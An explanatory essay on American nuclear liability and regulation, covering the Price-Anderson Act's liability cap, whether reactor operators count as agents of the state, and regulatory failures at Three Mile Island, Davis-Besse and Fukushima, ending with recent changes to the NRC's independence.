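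These rulings are legally consistent, because whether a court can help someone is a separate question from whether anybody has violated their rights. But the second ruling leaves the neighbours' complaint about consent largely unanswered. If they had no right to be free of the reactor, the government did not need their agreement to allow it, and only the amount of compensation was left to discuss.

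McMillan had also found that the cap denied the neighbours equal protection of the law, because the whole country would benefit from nuclear power while those who lived near an accident by "geographical happenstance" would bear the cost. He suggested that the power companies could share the cost through a pool, or that the Treasury could pay. The Supreme Court replied that encouraging private nuclear power was a good enough reason to treat these victims differently, and that Congress did not have to choose the fairest scheme. Congress has since made the companies' pool much larger but still limits its size.

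### If Congress pays little

The Supreme Court relied heavily on Congress's promise to take "whatever action is deemed necessary and appropriate" after a disaster. McMillan had compared this hope to the optimism of Dickens's Mr Micawber, who is always sure that something will turn up. He thought the Constitution required a reasonably certain way to obtain compensation, which the possible generosity of a future Congress did not provide.

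Burger argued that the promise was credible because Congress had paid after two earlier disasters without having promised anything. A cargo of ammonium nitrate fertiliser exploded at Texas City in 1947, and Congress passed a relief act in 1955. The Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed in 1976, and Congress authorised full compensation the same year.

Both examples show that Congress sometimes helps, but they are weaker support than Burger suggested. The Texas City victims waited eight years, during which the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed them nothing. The government had also produced the fertiliser in one disaster and built the dam in the other. After an accident at a private reactor, members of Congress might feel less responsible and argue that the industry or the state should pay. On the other hand, Congress had made no promise to the victims of either disaster, and breaking a written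 promise would be more embarrassing.

Suppose an accident at a large reactor caused $100 billion of damage and Congress voted $10 billion of relief. The relief and the industry's money together would give victims about 26 cents for each dollar they lost. They could argue that the Court had upheld the cap on the understanding that Congress would do better. But the opinion sets no minimum payment, and judges would be very reluctant to order Congress to spend more.

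The Court left open another way to sue. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, and the Tucker Act lets owners sue for the money. The neighbours had argued that an accident would amount to such a taking. Burger said that the Price-Anderson Act did not prevent them from suing under the Tucker Act, and left for "another day" whether they could win. They would have to persuade a court to treat damage from a privately run reactor as something the government had done. Even if they succeeded, they could recover money only for lost property and not for cancer or a death in the family.

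### Does compensation replace consent?

Governments often override people's refusal and compensate them. If a state takes a house to build a road, the owner cannot veto the road but is entitled to the value of the house. Most people accept this because the price is fair and payment is certain.

Price-Anderson pays only after an accident, and victims of a very large one may receive only a small part of their losses. It pays nothing to people who spend 40 years near a reactor that never fails, even if they worry about it every day. No payment restores a life, so compensation is a poor substitute for consent in the deadly accidents that people fear most.

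Full payment would not remove every objection either. Suppose a man takes his neighbour's car without asking, then returns it undamaged with a full tank and a generous hire fee. The neighbour may be better off, but he can still complain that nobody asked him. McMillan made a similar point about the Carolinas. Airlines could limit what they owed after a crash partly because passengers chose to fly, he said, whereas a reactor's neighbour "has no option at all". Neighbours can move away, as at least one of the people who sued Duke had done, but the reactor's owner does not pay for the move.

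The American philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette developed this criticism in *Nuclear Power and Public Policy* (1980) and in later books. She argues that the cap denies due process to people near reactors because it takes away part of their right to compensation for a danger they did not accept. She also finds the industry's position inconsistent, since companies should be willing to bear full liability for catastrophic accidents if these are as unlikely as they claim. In her later work she gives more weight to consent. She argues that people should have a real chance to understand and refuse a serious industrial risk, and that those who live closest to dangerous plants are often too poor to move.

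A company that wants a liability cap is not necessarily being inconsistent when it says an accident is very unlikely. It can sincerely believe this and still be unwilling to risk its existence on it, just as homeowners buy fire insurance without expecting a fire.

Her argument about consent is stronger, and the best reply to it is that no society could give every person a veto. About one and a half million people lived within 50 miles of McGuire in 1977. If each of them had a right to refuse, a single objector could have stopped the plant, and the same rule would stop airports, dams and chemical works. Refusing a reactor also exposes people to risks they did not choose, such as smoke from a coal plant built in its place. On this view, because any decision imposes risks on some people without their consent, a government should decide by a fair public procedure, keep the danger to each person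 low, and compensate those it harms.

This reply defeats the demand for individual consent, but it makes compensation more important. If people cannot refuse a risk because everyone benefits from it, then everyone who benefits should help to pay when it goes wrong. A cap that leaves victims to bear most of the losses from a catastrophe violates that principle. The reply is therefore a much better argument for allowing reactors than for limiting what victims can recover. It also assumes that a vote by elected representatives can stand in for the agreement of the people affected, which is a separate argument.

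Some arrangements fall between an individual veto and no veto. Finland's Nuclear Energy Act of 1987 required the government to obtain the host municipality's agreement before a major nuclear plant could go ahead. Local people can refuse collectively, so a company has to offer them something they value, but one objector cannot block a project that most of the town wants. However, the town that votes also gets the jobs and the tax revenue. A vote in McGuire's host community alone would have given no say to the nearly 300,000 people who lived in Charlotte in 1977, about 17 miles from the plant.

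## Does a licence make an operator an agent of the state?

Under American law, a reactor licence does not make its holder an agent of the state. An agent acts on somebody else's behalf and under their control. A driver who delivers a shop's parcels is the shop's agent, so if he carelessly knocks someone down, the shop normally has to pay. The NRC controls much of what a reactor operator does, but the operator makes and sells electricity on its own behalf, and the government is not liable for the operator's mistakes. Companies that run government-owned reactors come much closer to being agents of the state.

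### Permission, duty and delegated power

A liquor licence gives a bar permission to sell drinks. The owner acts for herself and can close whenever she likes. A water company may have a duty to serve, meaning it must supply every house in its area at a price regulators approve. A firm that writes parking tickets for a town has delegated power. Drivers must pay the fines even though they never agreed to deal with the firm.

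A reactor licence permits a company to run a plant but does not require it to, although the NRC can order an unsafe plant to stop. When owners closed seven reactors between 2013 and 2022 because they could not compete, they did not have to convince the NRC that the public could do without the electricity. By contrast, a firm hired by a town to write parking tickets would break its contract if it stopped writing them.

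Many operators also have a duty to serve and some delegated power, but these come from other laws. States usually require a utility to supply its customers, and often let it take private land for power lines if it pays the owner. A company that only sells electricity wholesale normally has no duty to supply households.

### The customer who sued her electricity company

The Constitution restrains governments and mostly leaves private companies to other laws. For example, a state cannot take someone's property without due process, which usually means notice and a chance to object. Lawyers call conduct "state action" when it counts as the government's own and these limits therefore apply.

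Catherine Jackson of York, Pennsylvania, argued that they should apply to her electricity company, Metropolitan Edison. The company had closed her account in 1970 over unpaid bills, then supplied the house under another resident's name. By October 1971 he had moved out and nobody was paying. An employee told Jackson that somebody had tampered with the meter, and she asked the company to put the account in the name of Robert Jackson, later identified as her 12-year-old son. Four days later the company cut off the power without further notice.

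In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Jackson by six votes to three. Justice William Rehnquist asked whether Pennsylvania was so closely involved in the disconnection of her electricity that a court could fairly treat it as the state's own act. Jackson pointed out that the company had a monopoly. Rehnquist doubted that the state had ever granted one, since the company was 39 years older than Pennsylvania's system of utility regulation, and he saw little connection between the monopoly and the disconnection.

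She also argued that electricity was an essential public service. Rehnquist replied that Pennsylvania required utilities to provide it but had never taken on that duty itself. The utility was heavily regulated, but the same system covered taxis, so if regulation were enough, a lone Philadelphia cab driver would also be acting for the state.

Justice William Douglas objected that the majority had dismissed these factors one at a time when it should have weighed them together. Justice Thurgood Marshall thought Pennsylvania had chosen to provide the equivalent of a public service through a private monopoly. Marshall's argument fits a traditional utility quite well, but not a reactor whose owner competes with gas plants and wind farms.

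The ruling is directly relevant to reactors because Metropolitan Edison also part-owned Three Mile Island and was running it during the 1979 accident.

Four years after Jackson lost, the Supreme Court decided a similar case about a utility owned by the city of Memphis. In *Memphis Light, Gas and Water Division v. Craft* (1978), it held that before cutting off customers' power, the utility had to tell them how to dispute a bill. The harm to customers was similar in both cases, but the Memphis utility was part of the government.

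### Does the NRC's approval change the answer?

The NRC examines a reactor much more carefully than Pennsylvania's utility commission examined Metropolitan Edison's rule on unpaid bills. The commission never held a hearing on that rule. The company filed it, and it took effect after 60 days because the commission did not object.

Rehnquist contrasted this with a 1952 case about a bus company in Washington, D.C., that played music to its passengers. The local commission had investigated the music, held a full hearing and concluded that it improved the journey. The NRC's review of a reactor looks more like that investigation. But Rehnquist added that a regulator's approval does not turn a company's practice into state action unless the regulator has "put its own weight" behind the practice by ordering it.

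A reactor licence normally fails this test, because the company asks for it and does not have to use it. The answer might be different if the NRC ordered an operator to vent radioactive gas to stop a containment from bursting. The company's staff would then be carrying out the government's decision.

Later courts have taken the same approach. In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), nursing homes had decided to move patients on Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes, to places offering less care. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a state is normally responsible for a private decision only if the state has coerced or significantly encouraged it. In a case published by FindLaw, a policyholder named Gayman complained that her insurance company had restructured itself with a state regulator's permission and extinguished her rights as a member. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals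 court, wrote that "the impetus and the actors remain private."

A reactor's neighbours can make a better argument from the word "encouraged" than Jackson could. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act to encourage private nuclear power, and the trial judge in *Duke Power* found that two plants would probably not exist without it. But *Blum* concerns encouragement of the particular decision that caused the complaint. Congress encouraged companies to build reactors, but it did not encourage them to delay repairs to a pump, for example. The state is therefore more closely involved in a reactor's existence than in most decisions about how to run it.

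### Taking land and regulating competitors

Rehnquist said that Jackson's case would have been "quite a different one" if Metropolitan Edison had been using a power such as eminent domain, the state's right to take private property for public use. Congress delegates that power to some companies. When federal regulators approve an interstate gas pipeline, the company can go to court to take the land it needs along the route, provided it pays. In *PennEast Pipeline v. New Jersey* (2021), the Supreme Court held that such a company could take land belonging to a state.

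An NRC licence gives a company no comparable power. When a pipeline company takes a strip of a farmer's field, the farmer loses some of his rights over it. A reactor built two miles away puts him in more danger, but he still owns the whole field. He has also lost the right to full compensation for a very large accident, but that is because Congress capped liability, not because the NRC licensed the reactor.

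The Constitution also limits the delegation of power over other people. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). Congress had passed a law that let companies that mined more than two-thirds of the country's coal, together with unions or other groups representing more than half of the miners, set maximum working hours for the whole industry. Companies that refused to join the scheme faced a heavy tax.

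The U.S. Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave public power to private parties whose interests might conflict with those of the people they were regulating. The Court said that producing coal was a private activity, but regulating its production was a job for government. The Court has since abandoned much of the opinion's narrow view of what Congress can regulate, but lawyers still cite this passage on private delegation.

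A reactor operator is on the producing side of that line. The industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations is closer to the other side, but it cannot close a plant. A law that let the largest nuclear companies set binding safety rules for their smaller competitors would be much more like the coal law. Congress could still let a private body advise the NRC. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court allowed a private corporation to help run a telephone subsidy scheme because a federal agency kept final authority.

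### Metzger's criticism

Under *Jackson* and *Blum*, courts ask whether the government was involved in a particular decision. In *Privatization as Delegation*, Metzger (2003) argues that this approach is backwards when governments hire companies to run public programmes.

Suppose a state hires two companies to run welfare offices. Officials check every decision at the first office and never visit the second. Under the current tests, people who lose their benefits at the first office have a better chance of constitutional protection because officials were involved in the decision, but people at the second office need that protection more. The tests also give the state a reason to supervise less, since it can avoid constitutional claims that way.

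Metzger proposes that courts first ask whether the company acts on the government's behalf. If it does, they should ask whether it is adequately held to constitutional limits. The Constitution need not apply to the company directly if, for example, people can appeal its decisions to a public official. Without any such safeguard, the delegation would be unconstitutional.

A private reactor operator would probably not meet the first condition, because it sells electricity rather than deciding who receives a government benefit or guarding the government's prisoners. Congress did set out in 1954 to develop atomic energy through private companies, which could mean that each operator is carrying out a public programme. But governments encourage farming and house-building too, and few people would call a subsidised farmer an agent of the state. Metzger distinguishes acting for the government from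 independent private activity that the government sponsors, though she admits that the line is often hard to draw. The Department of Energy's contractors are much easier to classify.

### Three operators at Oak Ridge

Oak Ridge, Tennessee, has examples of three different relations between a nuclear operator and the state. Kairos Power, a private company, received an NRC permit in 2023 to build a test reactor there. The Tennessee Valley Authority, which Congress created in 1933, applied in May 2025 for a permit to build a 300-megawatt power reactor. UT-Battelle, a non-profit contractor, runs a research reactor at Oak Ridge National Laboratory for the Department of Energy, which owns it.

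| | Kairos | Tennessee Valley Authority | UT-Battelle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the reactor | Kairos | The Authority, a federal corporation | The Department of Energy |
| Who decides whether to run it | The company's managers | A board that the President appoints | The Department |
| Who judges its safety | NRC | NRC | The Department |
| Who pays first after an accident | Insurers | Insurers | The federal government |
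| Most that the public can claim | $560 million | $16.3 billion | $16.6 billion |

The limits for Kairos and the Authority assume that their reactors are running.

The Tennessee Valley Authority is part of the federal government, so the Constitution applies to it whether or not it has a licence. In other ways the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) treats it like a private company. The NRC's liability rules have separate terms for federal agencies whose legal bills the Treasury pays, but the Authority pays its own from its electricity sales. It has seven reactors and would owe up to about $1.16 billion in premiums and surcharges after a large accident at any American plant. Congress gave it public authority long before the NRC existed, so that authority doesn't come from the NRC's licence. The same licence therefore cannot give public authority to a private company.

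The government chooses and pays for UT-Battelle's work. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Department of Energy can indemnify its contractors for everything they owe the public after a nuclear accident, so the taxpayer pays. The Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group's *Response to U.S. Department of Energy Notice of Inquiry* (2021) explains that Congress made this indemnity mandatory in 1988. Before then, officials had to decide that a contract carried a substantial nuclear risk, which was awkward to tell people living nearby. The indemnity covers anyone liable for the accident, including subcontractors that have no agreement with the Department.

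The government can still fine contractors for breaking safety rules, though a non-profit contractor need not pay more than the fee it earns under the contract. It can also prosecute managers and employees who knowingly break the rules. Rockwell, which ran the Rocky Flats nuclear weapons plant near Denver, pleaded guilty to environmental crimes in 1992 and paid an $18.5 million fine. The plant's neighbours settled their claims much later for about $375 million, which the federal indemnity covered.

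The Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group, whose members include Westinghouse and Bechtel, argues that the indemnity saves public money. It counts two large settlements, at Rocky Flats and at the Fernald uranium plant in Ohio, totalling about $453 million. Over the 28 years between the two settlements, private insurance would have cost the Department between $840 million and $3.36 billion. But those years did not include a catastrophe, which is mainly what the insurance would have been for. The group also sees no evidence that the indemnity makes contractors careless. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but nobody else seems to have good evidence that it does.

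Even these contractors count as the state only for some purposes. In *United States v. New Mexico* (1982), the Supreme Court let New Mexico tax companies that ran federal laboratories there, because they remained separate businesses earning their own profits. A company that acts for the government when it runs a reactor can therefore still be acting for itself when it receives its fee.

### Reactors the Department has approved since 2025

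After President Trump's executive orders of May 2025, the Department of Energy announced that it would use its own legal authority to approve at least three advanced test reactors by July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. Several companies are now seeking approval from the Department for reactors the Department would not own.

Two reactor projects in Idaho both need the Department of Energy's approval, but only one is for the government. BWXT is building a 1.5-megawatt mobile reactor for the Department of Defense, which will own it. This is ordinary government contracting. Oklo plans to build its own 75-megawatt reactor at Idaho National Laboratory and is receiving no Department of Energy money for it. Oklo would be acting for itself, much like a company with an NRC licence.

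Who would pay for an accident at a reactor like Oklo's depends partly on whether the contractors' indemnity applies. That indemnity covers work under a contract with the Department. In 2021 the Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group recommended that the Department's report to Congress call for clear confirmation that the indemnity also covers looser arrangements, such as cooperative agreements. If it did cover such a reactor, taxpayers could owe up to $16.6 billion for an accident at a project that a private company had chosen, owned and hoped to profit from. If it did not, and the company had no NRC licence either, victims might have to rely on ordinary lawsuits against the company.

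The Department also develops nuclear technology, and it is now judging the safety of reactors that the President wants built quickly. Congress tried to remove this conflict in 1974.

### Who answers when someone is hurt?

Operators mostly don't have the state's legal protection, which one might expect its agents to share. In *Cantor v. Detroit Edison* (1976), a shopkeeper claimed that a utility was destroying competition by giving its customers free light bulbs. Michigan's regulators had approved the scheme, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that the company had played a large enough part in the decision to be responsible under federal competition law.

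The same court reached a similar result for nuclear safety in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984). Karen Silkwood was a laboratory analyst at an Oklahoma plant that made plutonium fuel. Plutonium contaminated her and her apartment in 1974, and she died in a car crash soon afterwards. Her father sued for her estate, and a jury awarded $10.5 million, including $10 million to punish the company.

Kerr-McGee argued that federal law left no room for such a punishment, and federal investigators had found almost no breach of the rules in her case. The Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold the jury's power to punish the company. A year earlier it had ruled that states could not regulate nuclear safety, and a $10 million penalty may influence a company at least as much as a regulation. The majority acknowledged this tension but thought Congress had been willing to accept it, because Congress had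 assumed that injured people would keep their ordinary remedies under state law.

Congress changed some of those remedies in 1988. Dobbins (2019) explains in *Promise, Peril, and Procedure* that every lawsuit over a nuclear accident now counts as a federal case, even if it relies on state law, and that federal law displaces most state rules on nuclear safety. In *In re TMI* (1995), which arose from the Three Mile Island accident, the Third Circuit held that federal radiation limits define how careful an operator has to be, so the plant's neighbours had to show that the plant had released more radiation than those limits allowed.

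Suppose a plant released a small amount of radioactive gas, within the federal limits, and a neighbour managed to prove that it gave her cancer. Under this ruling she would lose, even if a jury thought the company should have released less. Following the NRC's rules excuses the operator for this kind of harm, but not after a disaster that the NRC declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", because the operator can then no longer argue that it took proper care. The NRC decided that the Three Mile Island accident did not qualify.

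Courts still disagree about how far federal law displaces state claims. In 2015 the Tenth Circuit let Rocky Flats' neighbours rely on Colorado's law of nuisance, which protects people's use of their land, even if they could not prove a nuclear accident as the Price-Anderson Act defines it. In 2021 the Sixth Circuit declined to follow that decision.

Government permission to do something dangerous does not normally cap what a company owes for the harm it causes. BP had federal approval to drill the well that blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. It later agreed to pay $20.8 billion, having waived a federal limit on some of its liability. Dobbins points out that this settlement was larger than the most the entire nuclear industry would then have owed after a reactor accident. It also exceeds today's limit of $16.3 billion.

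The regulator is much harder to sue. General Public Utilities, the parent company of Metropolitan Edison, sought about $4 billion from the government after Three Mile Island. It said the NRC had learned of a similar malfunction at an Ohio reactor in 1977 and failed to warn other operators. In *General Public Utilities v. United States* (1984), the Third Circuit dismissed the claim because federal law protects the government from lawsuits over officials' policy judgements. Neighbours who sued the NRC for licensing a dangerous plant would probably face the same obstacle.

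The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal body that runs reactors, has much less protection. In 2013 its workers were raising a fallen power line from the Tennessee River when the line struck a passing boat, killing one man and injuring another. The Supreme Court held in *Thacker v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (2019) that the Authority could not claim the protection that had shielded the NRC from suit. People can generally sue it over commercial activities, such as selling electricity, as they could sue a private company. If one of its reactors had an accident, the neighbours could therefore bring claims against the Authority, up to the liability cap, but probably not against the NRC for approving the reactor.

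## What happened when regulators or reactors failed?

Engineers had noticed the danger before the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima and the near-accident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Regulators had the power to make the operators deal with it but did not act in time. The operators later faced fines, lawsuits and, in Japan, a state takeover, while the regulators did not have to compensate anyone. Since 2025 President Trump has made the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission faster, smaller and less independent. No accident has followed, and supporters consider the change overdue.

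### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a pump failure shut down the second reactor at Three Mile Island. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure, then stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They misread other instruments too, decided the system held too much water, and cut back the emergency pumps that were refilling it. The leak lasted more than two hours, and about half the fuel melted.

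President Jimmy Carter asked a commission led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate. It concluded in October 1979 that the operators had turned a minor fault into a major accident, but it put much of the blame on the people who had prepared them badly. Their written procedures were confusing, and their training met the NRC's requirements but did not teach them to recognise this kind of leak. The commission also doubted that their employer, Metropolitan Edison, had enough expertise to run the plant.

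In the 1950s officials had decided to leave the quality of a plant's staff largely to its owner. The NRC inherited this approach and still tried to regulate "power plants not people", according to *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026), a history written for a group that promotes new energy technology.

The same fault had already occurred at Davis-Besse, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open there, and the operators cut off the emergency water. They noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor was running at only 9% of full power, so the fuel survived. Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, warned colleagues in February 1978 that the same mistake at full power could well have damaged the fuel. He wanted operators to leave the emergency pumps running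 until they were sure the reactor had enough water. The company had not sent this advice to its customers before the accident at Three Mile Island.

The NRC had also investigated the Ohio incident and did not warn other plants either, though a letter to a few control rooms might have prevented the worst accident in the history of American nuclear power. One of its inspectors, James Creswell, was so worried about Davis-Besse that he met two of the commissioners to raise his concerns six days before the accident.

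The Kemeny Commission criticised the NRC for concentrating on licensing at the expense of safety. Longstreth and colleagues report that the commission found "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy in key offices below the top". Many of the NRC's staff had come from the AEC and kept their old habits.

After the Three Mile Island accident, Metropolitan Edison paid the NRC a $155,000 fine, the most the law then allowed. In 1984 it pleaded guilty to using inaccurate leak tests before the accident, and paid a $45,000 fine and $1 million towards emergency planning. Its insurers compensated the public, and a court dismissed its parent company's claim against the NRC. The agency issued no new operating licences until February 1980. It stationed two inspectors at every plant, and in 1987 it issued eight times as many fines as it had in 1978.

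### The hole at Davis-Besse

A reactor's fuel sits inside a thick steel vessel with a bolted lid. In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through the lid's six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about a third of an inch thick still held back the cooling water, which was under more than 2,000 pounds of pressure per square inch when the reactor was running. The acid came from this water, which contains boron to help control the chain reaction and had been leaking through a cracked nozzle for years.

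The NRC was already looking for such cracks. Engineers had found dangerous cracks at the Oconee plant in South Carolina, and in August 2001 the agency asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect them by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's operator, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until it next refuelled the reactor, at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but then accepted a compromise that let it run until 16 February.

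The NRC's Inspector General, its internal investigator, reported in December 2002 that the staff had agreed to the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The Inspector General also wrote that the NRC seemed to want absolute proof of a safety problem before it would close a plant. The law instead allows a company to run a reactor only if the NRC has reasonable assurance that it is safe. The NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires. At Davis-Besse, however, the staff apparently let cost influence how quickly they demanded evidence, which is much harder for a court to detect.

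The agency's chairman, Richard Meserve, disputed the finding. The staff did not know about the hole, and they did make FirstEnergy shut the reactor down six weeks earlier than it wanted to. An inspection in December would have found the hole only about two months sooner. But the lid had been corroding for years. NRC analysts later estimated that the chance of core damage in the year before the shutdown was about 6 in 1,000, sixty times the agency's benchmark.

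FirstEnergy's own staff had the best chance of finding the corrosion. Photographs from the 2000 refuelling show rust-coloured deposits running down the lid, and workers had been changing air filters far more often than usual because rust and boron kept clogging them. The plant's licence allowed no leaks through the reactor vessel, but nobody cleaned the lid well enough to check for one.

The NRC had also been under pressure to go easier on operators. In 1994 consultants working for several utilities reported that inspectors often demanded more than the rules required, and 41% of the plant employees they surveyed said the NRC had retaliated when they refused a request. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut the agency's budget by a third unless it concentrated on significant risks. In 2000 the NRC introduced a new system that graded problems by their importance to safety. Both the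 industry and a former director of nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists liked it. The new system may well have been better than the old one, but Davis-Besse received good ratings under it until workers found the hole.

FirstEnergy paid the NRC $5.45 million, the agency's largest fine at the time. In 2006 the company admitted that employees had misled the NRC about past inspections and agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. Juries convicted two of its engineers, who received probation and small fines. Prosecutors charged nobody at the NRC. The plant stayed closed for two years, which cost the company about $600 million in repairs and lost electricity, much more than the fine and the settlement combined.

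### Unlimited liability at Fukushima

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), a private company, ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant on Japan's Pacific coast. In 2008 its engineers used a government earthquake forecast to estimate that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres. The company had prepared for 5.7 metres. Executives asked outside experts to study the forecast and built no new defences in the meantime. TEPCO gave the estimate to its regulator on 7 March 2011. Four days later an earthquake cut the plant's outside power, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded its emergency generators, and three reactors melted down.

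The regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, a conflict of interest much like the old AEC's. Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed an independent commission, which interviewed more than 1,100 people and reported in July 2012. It called the accident man-made and blamed regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the industry they are supposed to regulate. In the early 1990s, for example, regulators had considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of all electrical power. They decided this was unnecessary, then asked the companies to write the justification. The commission also found that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to flood the site could cut off all its power.

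Japan's 1961 compensation law makes the operator liable for damage without limit, even if it was not careless. The law excuses an operator when an exceptionally severe natural disaster causes the damage, but the government refused to let TEPCO use this exception. TEPCO had been required to hold only 120 billion yen (about $1.5 billion at the time) in insurance or similar security for the site.

By 2025 TEPCO had paid more than 11 trillion yen in compensation, over $70 billion at recent exchange rates and more than four times the whole American fund. The company could not have raised this money alone, and in a bankruptcy its bondholders would have been paid before the victims. The government therefore created a fund in 2011 that gives TEPCO the money to pay claims. In 2012 it also invested 1 trillion yen in the company in return for a controlling stake. TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear operators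 are repaying the fund over several decades, and electricity customers are bearing part of the cost.

Fukushima's victims have received far more than the American cap would have guaranteed them, but state money made this possible. Japan's 1961 law committed the government only to helping an operator if necessary and specified no sum, so it was about as vague as Congress's promise in the Price-Anderson Act. Japan's experience is some evidence that governments keep such promises after a famous disaster. TEPCO also survived unlimited liability. Its shareholders lost most of their money, but the company still owns another large nuclear plant on Japan's west coast.

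### Why nobody was at fault in court

About 3,700 people affected by the Fukushima accident sued the Japanese state for failing to make TEPCO prepare for a tsunami. Lower courts disagreed about the claim, and in June 2022 the Supreme Court of Japan rejected it by three votes to one. The majority reasoned that if the government had ordered TEPCO to act, the company would probably have built a sea wall designed for the tsunami it had estimated in 2008. The real tsunami was larger and came from a different direction, so it would have flooded the plant anyway. The dissenting judge, Mamoru Miura, thought regulators should also have made TEPCO protect its buildings against water that got past the wall.

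TEPCO's shareholders sued its former executives on the company's behalf. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay TEPCO about 13.3 trillion yen, far more than they could pay. The Tokyo High Court overturned the order in June 2025, holding that the earthquake forecast had not been reliable enough to oblige the executives to shut down the plant and strengthen its defences. The shareholders said they would appeal. In a separate criminal case, courts acquitted three former executives, and the Supreme Court upheld the remaining acquittals in March 2025.

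In 2022 the judges excused the state because a wall would not have prevented the accident, and in 2025 they excused the executives because the warning was too uncertain to act on. Both conclusions could be right, but together they are uncomfortable because they would leave executives little personal reason to fear ignoring an uncertain warning. A licence should prevent companies from waiting for certainty before they act. Victims still received compensation because the law did not require them to prove that TEPCO was at fault.

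### The case against a cautious regulator

People who want the NRC to move faster argue that caution can also lead to deaths. When the NRC delays a safe reactor, another power station usually supplies the electricity, and its smoke may cause deaths that accident reports don't count. In Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025, President Trump accused the agency of "trying to insulate Americans from the most remote risks" while ignoring the dangers of other fuels.

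Delaying a reactor can cause deaths if coal or gas plants supply the power instead. A 300-megawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time produces about 2.4 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Markandya and Wilkinson estimated in *Electricity Generation and Health* (2007) that air pollution in Europe caused about 25 deaths for every billion kilowatt-hours from coal and about three for gas. At those rates, a two-year delay would cause roughly 115 deaths if coal replaced the reactor's power and 13 if gas did. Modern American coal and gas plants are cleaner, so the death toll would probably be lower, but blocking a reactor through overly strict regulation could still do more harm than allowing one with a small chance of an accident.

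Reviews became much slower. Longstreth and colleagues report that the average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. At the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania, the first reactor took six years to go from construction permit to operating licence, and the second took thirteen. Rule changes during construction can force a company to redesign a half-built plant while it pays interest on its loans.

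It is much less clear that the NRC was the main obstacle. By 2010 utilities had applied to build 28 reactors, and the agency had hired about a thousand people to handle the work. Utilities dropped most of the projects because of the recession, cheap natural gas and fear after Fukushima. The two reactors they finished, in Georgia, ran far over budget. Their builders needed NRC approval for 180 design changes, but they also had too few skilled workers and suppliers. A faster regulator would have helped these projects without making nuclear power cheap.

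### Who controls the NRC?

Executive Order 14300 also required the NRC to revise all its regulations within 18 months and to cut staff outside reactor licensing. More than 25 sets of new rules followed. Three weeks after signing the order, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democrat who had earlier chaired the commission. No president had fired an NRC commissioner before. According to a ProPublica investigation published by Grist, Hanson had spoken publicly about the importance of the agency's independence, and the President's team explained the dismissal by saying that organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction".

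ProPublica also obtained records of a 2025 meeting led by Seth Cohen, a lawyer who had joined the government through the cost-cutting team known as DOGE. Cohen told Energy Department officials, "Assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do." The remark does not prove that the NRC obeyed, but Cohen worked on rewriting the NRC's rules and later became the Energy Department's chief counsel for nuclear policy. Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC under President Obama, told ProPublica that the agency was no longer an independent regulator.

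The law that created the NRC allows a president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. That protection has probably gone. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not stop the President from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer and competition law. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) quotes the Chief Justice's reason, that the commission "unquestionably exercises executive power". The NRC also exercises executive power when it fines a company or orders a shutdown. Another law firm, DLA Piper, expects the ruling to cover the heads of most independent regulatory agencies (*Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence*, 2026). The case was not about the NRC, but it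 would be surprising if the agency were an exception.

A president's power to dismiss the regulator is not necessarily bad for safety, because a president could also use it to make regulation stricter. In 1979 the Kemeny Commission wanted to replace the regulator's five commissioners with a single administrator whom the President could remove, because it thought nobody was clearly in charge. Carter kept the five-member commission and gave its chairman more power. The regulators at Davis-Besse and Fukushima were too accommodating to the companies, and the commissioners' legal protection from dismissal did not prevent the mistake at Davis-Besse.

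Trump wants to quadruple the country's nuclear output. He now promotes reactors and can dismiss the people who regulate them, which largely restores the conflict of interest that Congress tried to end in 1974. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, rejects this view. In *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*, Acharya (2026) reports Nieh's argument that regulators must act faster because demand for power is growing.

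The White House also reviews the NRC's rules before the public sees them. An earlier order, Executive Order 14215, gave this job to an office that had long reviewed the rules of ordinary departments. The NRC used to publish early drafts and discuss them with companies and local groups. Longstreth and colleagues, who support many of the reforms, want it to do so again, and complain that people now have only 30 days to comment on complicated proposals. The NRC allowed about 47 days for the radiation rule it proposed in July 2026, but that is still little time for a local group to find an expert.

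### Less outside advice

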